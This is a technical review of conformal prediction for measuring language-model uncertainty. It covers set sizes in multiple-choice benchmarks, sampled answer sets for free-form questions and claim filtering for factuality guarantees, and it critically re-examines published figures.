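HaluDial and HaluSum originally had two options per question. Ye and colleagues added two more by drawing replies or summaries at random from other questions. A model may be able to rule these out because they are off topic. If it then guessed between the two original options, it would get 50% of the questions right, and its answer sets would need to average 1.8 options for 90% coverage. A fairly small set on these two tasks can therefore reflect the ability to recognise a topic, without any ability to detect made-up content.

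Each model answers under three prompts: one with no instruction, one with a general instruction and one with an instruction written for the task. All three include one to five worked examples, depending on the task. The option probabilities come from the model's raw scores for the letters, as in Kumar and colleagues' study. The benchmark uses half of the questions to calibrate the threshold and the other half to test it, with an error rate α of 0.1. The published set sizes are averages over the three prompts and two nonconformity scores, LAC and APS.

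### LAC and APS on one question

LAC stands for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers". It is the score from the earlier worked example, 1 minus the option's probability. APS, short for "adaptive prediction sets", also takes the other options into account:

APS score = the sum of the probabilities of all options at least as likely as this one, including itself

The table applies both scores to one question.

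| Option | Probability | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| E, "I don't know" | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| F, "None of the above" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Each score needs its own calibration, so each has its own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.85 for LAC and 0.92 for APS, LAC returns {A} and APS returns {A, B, C}. One of the benchmark's MMLU questions, about muscle fatigue during repeated sprints, shows the same pattern. For the model Yi-34B, LAC returned only the correct option, A, under all three prompts, while APS returned {A, B, D}, {A, F} and {A, E}.

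In theory, LAC gives the smallest average set, but it may cover hard questions too rarely and easy ones too often. APS is meant to correct this, but it produces larger sets. Both scores have since become standard. *URAG* (2026), for example, uses them to test models that answer multiple-choice questions with the help of retrieved documents.

APS has a side effect in this benchmark. If option A had a probability of 0.97, its APS score would also be 0.97. That is above the threshold of 0.92, so the set would be empty although the model is almost certain. Ye and colleagues fill every empty set with the most likely option, which in such cases is usually right. This probably explains why APS covered more than the required 90%, since the conformal procedure by itself gives coverage close to 90% with any score unless many values are tied. (The version of APS in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token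 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) has a random term to make coverage exact, which the benchmark's version lacks.)

### Set sizes and what they measure

The main experiment covers eleven open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for eight of them, averaged over the five tasks. The published set size is the mean of the LAC and APS columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, LAC | Coverage, APS | Set size, LAC | Set size, APS | Set size, published |
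|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 1.64 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 90.5% | 94.4% | 2.07 | 2.68 | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 2.14 | 2.71 | 2.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 90.3% | 92.9% | 2.31 | 2.82 | 2.56 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 3.22 | 3.61 | 3.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
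| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 3.75 | 3.74 | 3.75 |

A model can reach a set size of 3.6 out of six options by guessing. Random scores on a four-option question give sets averaging 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options at 90% coverage, and a model gets the same result here if it rules out E and F, which are never right, and guesses among the other four. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) compares its results with the same kind of baseline. MPT-7B and Falcon-7B are at about this level, and their accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 3.7 options that Kumar and colleagues report for formal logic is also no better than guessing.

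Set size stops distinguishing between models once they answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. Qwen-14B passed 90% on CosmosQA and HellaSwag, where its LAC sets averaged 1.00 and 1.01 options. Even a model with 99% accuracy could not average below 1.00, because the benchmark puts at least one option in every set. To compare strong models by set size on these questions, a tester would have to choose a much lower error rate.

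Between these extremes, more accurate models mostly have smaller sets. Ranking the eleven models by average accuracy and by average set size gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The two measures can differ because accuracy depends only on the model's top choice, whereas set size also depends on how highly the model scores the correct answer when its top choice is wrong. On HaluSum, InternLM-7B and Qwen-7B had similar accuracy (34.4% and 32.5%), but Qwen-7B was evidently better at ruling options out, since its LAC sets contained 2.93 options on average, compared with 4.43 for InternLM-7B.

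Set size also indicates how likely the model is to be right on an individual question. Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's MMLU answers by set size. When the LAC set had one option, that option was right 80% of the time. The model's top choice was right 41% of the time when the set had three options and 13% when it had six. With APS, the figures were 93% for one option and 64% for three. LAC's single-option sets therefore had about twice the 10% error rate that the coverage target might suggest. Kumar and colleagues had found coverage close to 90% for such sets in most subjects, so their result does not carry over to every model.

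### Accurate models with larger sets

Ye and colleagues' most prominent claim is that a more accurate model can be less certain. They support it with four pairs of models in which the much more accurate model has larger answer sets. The table lists the more accurate model in each pair first. The last two columns show the results with LAC alone, and with both scores when the questions have no options E and F.

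| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Set size, published | Set size, LAC only | Set size, no E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluDial | InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| MMLU | Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| HaluSum | InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

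The evidence is weaker than it looks. On HaluDial, the sets differ in size by only 0.04 options, and Ye and colleagues give no error bars. With LAC alone, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in three of the four pairs.

The HellaSwag pair shows why averaging results from LAC and APS can mislead. With APS, Qwen-14B's sets averaged 3.03 options and covered 99.2% of the answers, while Yi-6B's averaged 2.22 and covered 94.9%. Because Qwen-14B's sets also covered more answers, their larger size alone does not show that the model was less certain. With LAC, both models had coverage close to 90%, and Qwen-14B's sets were smaller by half an option.

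The same problem affects the whole benchmark. Average coverage ranges from 90.2% for MPT-7B and Falcon-7B to 92.9% for Qwen-14B, and it tends to be higher for more accurate models. The published set sizes therefore probably understate those models' advantage. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) warns that set size can't show which method is more efficient when coverage differs, and adds a comparison at matched coverage. LLM-Uncertainty-Bench has no such comparison, although its LAC results come close to one.

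Options E and F also distort the results because they are never correct, so including one makes a set larger without improving coverage. This penalises a model for giving some probability to "I don't know", even though that might be a sensible response to a hard question. Removing the two options reverses the order in all four of Ye and colleagues' pairs, although they say that set sizes stay relatively consistent without the options and that including them measures uncertainty more accurately.

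Part of this reversal may have a technical cause. The least likely option always has an APS score of 1, and a model that guesses among four options ranks the correct answer last about a quarter of the time. More than 10% of its calibration scores are then 1, so the threshold is also 1 and every APS set contains all four options. This would explain why MPT-7B's average set grew from 3.57 to 3.74 options when two options were removed. It could also explain the narrow reversal on HaluSum. It is less likely to explain the other three pairs, in which the more accurate model's sets shrank by about half an option.

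Some exceptions remain. For example, without options E and F, Gemma-7B had slightly larger sets on HaluSum than Qwen-7B (2.96 versus 2.84), although its accuracy was 8 points higher. Overall, though, more accurate models have smaller sets. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) also found that better models needed smaller sets to reach the same coverage. Ye and colleagues are right that accuracy does not fully determine set size, but their data give little evidence of large conflicts between the two.

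### Model size and instruction tuning

Ye and colleagues also report that larger models can be more uncertain than smaller ones, but this happened only on some tasks. Averaged over all five tasks, the larger model had smaller answer sets in every family they tested. The table gives the published averages.

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8 billion | 42.3% | 3.38 |
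| Qwen | 7 billion | 59.9% | 2.63 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 74.0% | 2.17 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | 78.1% | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 46.5% | 3.09 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 60.4% | 2.56 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 72.2% | 2.16 |

The exceptions include Qwen-72B, which was more accurate than Qwen-14B on CosmosQA and HaluDial but had larger sets on both. Without options E and F, Qwen-72B had smaller sets than Qwen-14B on HaluDial (1.59 options versus 1.67) but still had larger ones on CosmosQA (1.52 versus 1.41). The order of the three Llama 2 models stayed the same when Ye and colleagues varied the error rate from 5% to 30%, so the order does not depend on the choice of 10%.

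The results on instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, are more consistent. Ye and colleagues tested the tuned models in both the chat format used in their training and the plain format used for the base models. For Llama 2, the chat format lowered accuracy and enlarged the sets at all three sizes. The plain format improved the accuracy of the two smaller models, but their sets were still larger than those of the base models. Yi and Falcon also had larger sets after tuning, in both formats. DeepSeek's results were mixed, because the 67-billion-parameter model did not have larger sets in the plain format.

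Tuning therefore usually made these models' sets larger, sometimes even when it improved their accuracy. These results also average LAC and APS, so higher coverage may account for part of the increase. The finding may not apply to newer models. Tao and colleagues found that tuning improved the AUROC of token probability at most of the Qwen3 sizes they compared, although they scored whole responses rather than single letters.

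### GPT-4 and a newer open model

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not supply option probabilities, so Ye and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each MMLU question and used the frequency of each option instead. GPT-4 got 81.75% of the questions right with an average set size of 1.65, better on both measures than any open model in the study. GPT-3.5 got 63.0% right with an average set size of 3.05.

Ye and colleagues checked the method on Qwen-72B, whose probabilities they could read directly. Sampling gave an average set size of 2.43 options with 90.5% coverage, while the true probabilities gave 2.33 options with 93.3% coverage. Ye and colleagues consider the approximation high quality, but it loses some information, partly because many options never appear in 50 samples. These options all have a frequency of zero, so LAC must include all of them or none. GPT-3.5's sets may therefore be too large compared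 with those of open models. Gemma-7B, for instance, had nearly the same accuracy on MMLU (62.2%) but an average set size of 2.72.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives results for a later open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the usual four-option version of MMLU. At 95% coverage, the sets contained about 2.6 options on average, compared with 3.8 for random guessing. Average set size doesn't show how often a method returns more than one option. Two conformal methods had average sizes of 2.60 and 2.63, but one returned more than one option on 78% of the questions and the other on 54%. If a person has to review every set with several options, the second method would leave 24 fewer sets to review per 100 questions.

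### Set size and entropy

Entropy is a simpler measure of uncertainty because it needs only the option probabilities and no calibration questions. Ye and colleagues argue that it is less reliable because it does not depend on whether the model is right. If the correct option had the highest probability, swapping that probability with a wrong option's would make the model's answer wrong without changing the entropy.

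To compare entropy with conformal prediction, LLM-Uncertainty-Bench converts entropy H into a number of options, 2^H, which is 6 when all six options are equally likely. For InternLM-7B, the average number of options was almost the same with entropy (3.40) as with conformal prediction (3.41). But entropy's coverage ranged from 83.4% on MMLU to 96.3% on HellaSwag, while conformal coverage stayed between 90.1% and 93.3%. This steadier coverage is a practical advantage, but it is hardly surprising, because the conformal method used 5,000 labelled questions per task to set its threshold and entropy used none.

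Ye and colleagues also claim that conformal prediction gives better-calibrated uncertainty. The conformal method's expected calibration error was 8.35%, compared with 8.46% for entropy and 8.61% for the highest option probability. On MMLU, all three had an error of 15.83%. A difference of 0.11 percentage points in a test of one model is too small to support the claim.

### Eighteen models that read images

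Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, applied the method to 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their six datasets cover science diagrams, school science, visual mathematics, medical images and college-level questions from many fields. They kept the error rate of 0.1 and the even split into calibration and test questions. For 16 of the models, they used the token probabilities of the option letters. The table shows results for seven of these 16, averaged over the six datasets.

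| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, LAC | Coverage, APS | Set size, LAC | Set size, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.2% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 55.5% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 91.2% | 92.5% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
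| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 32.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 4.7 | 4.8 |

As in the older benchmark, LAC produced smaller sets than APS, and APS sets contained the correct answer more often than required. For InternVL3 2B on ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, APS sets averaged 3.0 options and contained the correct answer 99.9% of the time, while LAC sets averaged 1.1 options and contained it 90.9% of the time.

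Azad and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Ye and colleagues about how uncertainty relates to accuracy and model size. They report a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and set size, and say that larger models consistently have better uncertainty estimates. The two studies have similar data, however. In both, larger models have smaller sets on average, with exceptions on single datasets. For example, Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Gemma 3 4B on the visual mathematics dataset MathVision but had larger LAC sets (5.1 options versus 4.7). Ye and colleagues emphasise such exceptions, while Azad and colleagues emphasise the averages. The newer study did not compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, so it does not test the older result on tuning.

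Azad and colleagues conclude that models that know more also know better what they don't know. Smaller sets are weak evidence for this, since a more accurate model needs fewer options for 90% coverage even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying its errors. The average set sizes also combine questions with different numbers of options. On MMMU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, guessing would require about nine options for 90% coverage, and LLaVA 1.5 7B's LAC sets averaged 9.2. Even the best model, InternVL3 8B, needed 6.8. These large sets affect a model's overall average more than sets from datasets with five or six options.

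Two of the study's models provide better evidence against entropy than the small difference in calibration error does. Gemma 3 4B had an average entropy of 0.18 and InternVL3 8B had 0.61, so by that measure Gemma was much more certain. But Gemma was overconfident: it was right less often (41.9% compared with 56.8%) and needed larger LAC sets (4.4 options compared with 3.2). Azad and colleagues nevertheless describe their entropy results as mirroring the conformal ones.

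Two other parts of the study are less reliable. One is its third nonconformity score, the margin, which the paper defines as the difference between the two highest probabilities. By that definition, every option of a question has the same score, so each set would contain either all the options or none before any correction for empty sets. The published results do not fit this pattern, since InternVL3 8B's sets contained an average of 1.0 option on ScienceQA. The calculation must have differed from the printed formula, which makes the margin results hard to interpret.

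The other involves Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which do not supply token probabilities. Azad and colleagues instead asked them to write a likelihood for each option. They checked this approach on GPT-4o mini, for which they had both written likelihoods and token probabilities. The average correlation between the two was only 0.29, and on MMMU-Pro it was 0.04, though they call the agreement moderate to strong. The published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are identical on all six datasets, with an accuracy of 73% and LAC sets of 2.98 options. Those for GPT-4o mini are also identical across the datasets, with an accuracy of 62%, although its accuracy in the main experiment ranged from 24% to 72%. These identical figures are almost certainly a mistake, so they are not a sound basis for comparing these models with the others.

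## Conformal answer sets for free-form questions

With a multiple-choice question, a conformal method scores every option and keeps those within a threshold. A free-form question has no list of options, and a model could write any sequence of tokens, so it is impossible to score every possible answer. A rule such as "all texts with a probability above 0.01" does not give users a readable set. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. "Rembrandt", "Rembrandt van Rijn" and "It was Rembrandt" each get only part of the probability the model gives to the painter, so a wrong answer with a single wording can have a higher probability than any of them.

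### Sampling a list of candidates

The usual substitute is to let the model write the options. Suppose the question is who painted *The Night Watch*, and the model answers it 20 times. Grouping the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, gives 12 for Rembrandt in various wordings, five for Frans Hals, two for Vermeer and one for Rubens. A simple nonconformity score is 1 minus the group's share of the samples, so the four groups score 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95.

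To calibrate the threshold, the user repeats these steps on questions with known answers, records the score of the group that matches each reference answer, and applies the same formula as before to those scores. If the threshold is 0.80, the set for the new question is {Rembrandt, Frans Hals}.

When no group of sampled answers matches the reference answer, the right answer has no score, so the method has to give it an infinite score, the worst possible. Suppose this happens for 15 of 100 calibration questions. With a target of 90%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. Only 85 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains everything the model sampled. Even then, only about 85% of the sets contain a right answer. No choice of score or threshold can do better, because the sets can include only sampled answers.

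Leaving out the 15 questions for which the model never samples a right answer gives a finite calibration threshold, but coverage over all questions still cannot exceed 85%. The guarantee then applies only to questions for which the model samples a right answer at least once. If 90% of the sets for those questions contain a right answer, coverage over all questions is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

### Twenty answers per question on TriviaQA

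Ye and colleagues met this ceiling when they extended their multiple-choice benchmark to free text. They sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used each answer's perplexity as its nonconformity score. They did not group answers by meaning, and they counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference exactly. The target was again 90%.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Set size |
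|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 88.9% | 76.5% | 2.63 |
| Llama-2-13B | 83.9% | 71.8% | 2.40 |
| Qwen-14B | 82.8% | 66.6% | 3.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.8% | 64.9% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 78.4% | 57.5% | 6.12 |
| Qwen-7B | 77.9% | 59.4% | 5.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 76.5% | 55.7% | 6.27 |

All seven models missed the target, although every model in the main experiment averaged more than 90% on the multiple-choice tasks. Ye and colleagues explain that the 20 samples may not include a correct answer, and note that stronger models come closer to the target. Larger sets did not make up for a weaker model. Falcon-7B's sets had more than twice as many answers as Llama-2-13B's but contained a correct one less often.

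The coverage figures may not be the exact ceilings. The sets averaged at most 6.3 answers out of 20 samples, so the experiment must have either counted repeated answers only once or left out some samples. If it left out samples, some of them could have been correct, in which case the threshold would account for part of the shortfall. Exact matching also lowers coverage because it rejects some correct answers.

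### Conformal Language Modeling

Taking 20 samples for every question is wasteful if the first is often right. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling itself. Their method draws one answer at a time and applies three thresholds:

1. It rejects the answer if its estimated quality is too low.
2. It rejects the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set.
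3. Otherwise it adds the answer, and stops if its confidence in the whole set is high enough.

A simplified case shows why a stopping rule can work. If every sample had a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others, it would take seven samples to have at least a 90% chance of including a right answer. The probability is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%, with seven samples and about 88% with six. In practice the chance of being right is unknown and differs from question to question, so the method decides when to stop using the probability the model gives to each sampled answer, adjusted for length. One version stops when the highest score in the set is high enough, and another stops when the sum of the scores is high enough.

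Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds by statistical testing. Suppose the user accepts an error rate of 30%, and a combination of thresholds fails on 22 of 100 calibration questions. A combination with a true error rate of 30% would do this well only 4.8% of the time, so this one passes a test at the 5% level. With 23 failures, the figure would be 7.6% and it would not pass. Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the method ranks them on separate data, tests them in that order and stops at the first that does not pass. At least 95% of calibration sets then lead to thresholds that keep the error rate within the limit. This guarantee is stricter than the usual one, which averages over calibration sets.

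The experiments covered three tasks, with at most 20 samples per input.

| Task | Model | When an output counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | A second model finds the same 14 labels in it as in the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Its word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-L) is at least 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | It matches a reference answer exactly |

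Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the error rate never exceeded the chosen limit on any task. On TriviaQA, the two stopping rules based on probability gave sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples, averaged over the error limits tested. For reports and summaries, a fixed number of samples gave sets of competitive size, but stopping on the best answer's score wasted fewer samples. The models are now very old, but the method works with any model that supplies samples and their probabilities.

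The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the rule for what counts as acceptable. In one published example, the method stopped at the third X-ray report, which counted as correct although it placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left, because the labels do not distinguish the two sides. In another, about boat debris found off Oregon, the method drew 19 summaries and kept eight, rejecting the rest as too similar. Only the nineteenth counted as acceptable, although the sixteenth had nearly the same meaning in slightly different words.

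Quach and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest error rate their method can guarantee is roughly the rate that remains after all 20 samples. If the user asks for a lower rate, no combination of thresholds passes the test, and the method returns no sets.

### Methods that need only the generated text

*API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a score for models that do not supply token probabilities. The score combines how often the model gives an answer with how similar the sampled answers are in meaning. Frequency alone leaves many ties, because every answer that appears once in 20 samples has the same share. The paper reports that, on multiple-choice and free-form questions, the score mostly did better than conformal methods that use the model's raw scores.

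*ConU* (2024) also scores answers by their agreement with other samples. In experiments with seven models and four free-form datasets, it reports that coverage met the target at a range of error rates, including 5% and 1%. However, ConU's definition of coverage includes only questions for which the samples contain a right answer, as Azizi points out in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*. Without this condition, the ceiling would keep most models below 99% coverage on trivia questions, since few could sample a right answer that often. If the samples contain a right answer for 85% of questions, 99% coverage under this condition is only about 84% of all questions. A user can't tell which questions meet the condition, so this coverage is not comparable with the figures from Ye and colleagues.

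### Estimating the lowest reachable error rate

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep every question in the calculation and estimate the ceiling in advance. They sample a fixed number of answers to each of n calibration questions and compute

minimum risk level = (calibration questions with no acceptable sample) ÷ (n + 1)

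With 199 calibration questions, 30 of which have no acceptable sample, the minimum risk level is 30/200, or 15%. The method then promises coverage only if the user's error rate α is at least that high. It ranks the samples by a reliability score and looks for the smallest sets for which

(calibration questions whose set has no acceptable answer + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

This condition is slightly stricter than the published minimum. In the example, 30 failures remain even when the sets contain every sample, so α must be at least 31/200, or 15.5%. With the 2,000 calibration questions that Li and colleagues used per dataset, the difference is only 0.05 percentage points.

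The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, including trivia, medicine and finance, with 20 samples per question. As the theory predicts, coverage typically missed the target when α was below the minimum risk level, and was close to the target or higher when α was above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less. A stricter standard for an acceptable answer raised it. By default, an answer counted as acceptable if a similarity model scored its match with the reference answer at 0.7 or higher. Two different dates or names can score that high, so some of the answers counted as acceptable may have been wrong.

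Changing the reliability score barely affected coverage but clearly affected set size. Merging near-duplicate answers also made the sets smaller. Coverage thus depends mainly on calibration and on which answers the model can produce, while a better score leaves the user fewer unnecessary answers to read.

The minimum risk level applies to a whole collection of questions. If a model's minimum is 15%, a user can tell that 90% coverage is impossible, but not which questions make it impossible.

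### A label for everything else

Another way to handle the ceiling is to flag individual questions whose right answer may not be among the samples. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add a label that a set can include, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not sampled. A set with this label always counts as covering the right answer, so any coverage target is reachable. But such a set gives the user no guarantee, so their method, CPQ, is designed to use the label as rarely as possible with a limited number of samples.

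CPQ estimates the chance that the next answer would be new with a classical formula, the Good–Turing estimator:

missing probability = (groups that appear exactly once) ÷ (number of samples)

In the *Night Watch* example, only Rubens appears once, so the estimate is 1/20, or 5%. To decide whether to continue sampling, CPQ estimates how much one more sample would lower this figure:

expected reduction = 2 × (groups that appear exactly twice) ÷ (number of samples)²

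Only Vermeer appears twice, which gives a reduction of 2/400, or half a percentage point. CPQ stops sampling when the reduction is too small to justify another sample, which saves samples for questions where they help more. It then calibrates a threshold in the usual way. The nonconformity score of the label is 2 minus the missing probability, while sampled answers score at most 1. With a threshold of 1.9, for example, the label would appear only for questions with an estimated missing probability of at least 10%.

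Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, using the same average number of samples for CPQ as for the baselines. The last column of the table, calculated from the other results, shows how often a set without the label contained the right answer.

| Task | Target | Method | Coverage, counting the label | Sets with the label | Right answer in sets without it |
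|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | Conformal Language Modeling | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 48% |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | CPQ | 61% | 7% | 58% |
| GSM8K | 95% | Conformal Language Modeling | 93% | 70% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 95% | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 82% |
| GSM8K | 95% | CPQ | 95% | 16% | 94% |
| Date questions | 70% | Conformal Language Modeling | 68% | 32% | 53% |
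| Date questions | 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 55% |
| Date questions | 70% | CPQ | 71% | 25% | 61% |

CPQ used the label least on all three tasks, and its sets without the label were right most often. The comparison favours CPQ somewhat, because the baselines had no such label until Noorani and colleagues added it. Each task had only 250 or 300 questions, and the results varied considerably between random splits. The models were Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B.

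On the date questions, CPQ met its 70% coverage target, but the last column also shows that only about 61% of the sets without the label contained the right answer. The guarantee applies to the average over both kinds of set, and labelled sets count as correct by definition.

### Predicting which questions have a match

Azizi calls the share of questions for which some sampled answer matches the reference "matchability", and measures it on newer models. His method, CAELUM, has the model restate each question in five ways and answer each version ten times, for 50 answers. It groups the answers by meaning and scores each group by the combined share of all larger groups, much as APS does. It also produces larger sets for questions whose answers differ more. The main test covers three small open models and six datasets with 2,104 questions in total. The table shows coverage and average set size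 for a coverage target of 90%.

| Dataset | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1%, 1.82 | 81.1%, 2.27 | 67.8%, 1.74 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0%, 1.20 | 73.3%, 1.61 | 55.6%, 1.51 |
| PopQA | 53.3%, 1.74 | 48.7%, 3.57 | 37.3%, 1.94 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7%, 1.77 | 34.0%, 2.31 | 20.7%, 1.66 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7%, 1.30 | 73.3%, 3.90 | 63.3%, 2.17 |
| AmbigInst | 93.5%, 1.00 | 85.9%, 2.32 | 93.5%, 1.96 |

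Only two of the 18 combinations reached the target, both on AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous instructions. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equaled matchability, so the sets included every right answer the model had sampled. The matchability ceilings may be too high, because Azizi had a judge recheck apparent mismatches between samples and references, but not all of the apparent matches.

Set size is a poor guide to uncertainty on free-form questions. On multiple-choice questions, an inaccurate model needs large sets to reach 90% coverage. On SimpleQA, however, Gemma's sets averaged only 1.66 answers, although about four in five contained no correct answer. Gemma often repeated the same few wrong answers, and a set can only include answers the model has sampled.

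Adjusting the sets for disagreement made little difference. CAELUM distinguishes disagreement between restatements of the question, which may indicate ambiguity, from disagreement among answers to the same restatement, which may indicate ignorance. Over four random splits, its sets averaged about 2.21 answers, the same as a simpler version that ignores the second kind. A cruder rule based on the share of the largest group gave much smaller sets but somewhat lower coverage. For Ministral on TriviaQA, it averaged 1.07 answers with 76.7% coverage, compared with CAELUM's 2.27 answers and 81.1%.

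A larger model raised the ceiling only modestly. Matchability over all questions was 61.1% with Qwen3 8B and 66.0% with Qwen3 32B, and the larger model still matched only 36.6% of SimpleQA questions.

Azizi therefore trains a classifier to predict from the question alone, before the model answers, whether the samples will include a match. The method then calibrates on the questions that the classifier accepts and makes a promise only for those. If a share ρ of the accepted questions has no match after all, coverage among them satisfies

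1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.08, coverage is between 82% and 92%. If ρ exceeds α, the target cannot be met even for the accepted questions.

The classifier raised coverage, but the average stayed below the 90% target. In a larger test that added Qwen3 14B and 32B, average coverage was 74% among accepted questions and 65% overall. This average includes only the 78 of 120 runs in which Azizi could train a usable classifier, so it is somewhat favourable. The largest gains were on PopQA, but 19 of the 20 runs there still failed a check against the target.

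A separate detector also uses the 50 sampled answers, and adds an abstention label when none appears to be right. The label counts as correct only if no sampled answer matches the reference. Averaged over 29 combinations of model and dataset, the detector used the label on 45.9% of questions and reached 92.4% coverage, counting the label. CPQ's calibration step used the label on 84.8% of questions, far more than a 90% target requires, and reached 98.7% coverage. The detector's labels were also correct more often (57% compared with 38%), though many were still unnecessary.

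The Good–Turing estimate was poor at detecting questions without a match. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance, compared with 0.78 for the detector. The formula estimates how likely the model is to give a new answer, which differs from how likely the right answer is to be missing. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, no group appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the right answer is missing.

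## Conformal filtering of the claims in a long answer

A set of candidate answers is convenient when each candidate is a name or a date, but someone who asks for a biography would not want five versions, each possibly wrong in a different place. Claim filtering instead returns a single text with the doubtful claims removed. The claim-level test in LM-Polygraph ranks claims by uncertainty but does not determine how many to remove. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use conformal prediction to choose the cut-off, so that all the remaining claims are true with a probability that the user sets. They call this conformal factuality.

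The shortened text acts as a prediction set. "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for every possible birthplace in Kentucky, so it represents the set of all more specific answers that imply it. Dropping a detail enlarges this set, just as a looser threshold adds options to a multiple-choice set. The method doesn't have to list the set's members, so it avoids scoring every text that a model could write.

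### From four claims to a threshold

A language model splits the answer into claims, and a scoring method gives each claim a confidence score. For calibration, people label the claims in n answers as true or false. The table shows one such answer, with invented scores.

| Claim | Confidence score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.9 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.8 | Yes |
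| She died in Paris | 0.6 | No |
| Her daughter Irène won a Nobel Prize | 0.5 | Yes |

If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, 0.6 is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from this answer. It also removes the true claim about Irène. In general, an answer's lowest safe threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the bottom of the scale if all its claims are true.

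The user then ranks the lowest safe thresholds of all n calibration answers and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.2, this is the 16th smallest. If that threshold is 0.7 and a new answer has four claims that score 0.95, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.3, the filter keeps the first two, and a language model merges them into readable text.

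The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the answers are exchangeable, the counting argument for prediction sets applies, so this unknown threshold is no higher than the chosen one with probability 16/20. When it is no higher, the filter removes all of the answer's false claims. The probability that every remaining claim is true is therefore at least 1 − α. When no thresholds are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method is not much stricter than it needs to be.

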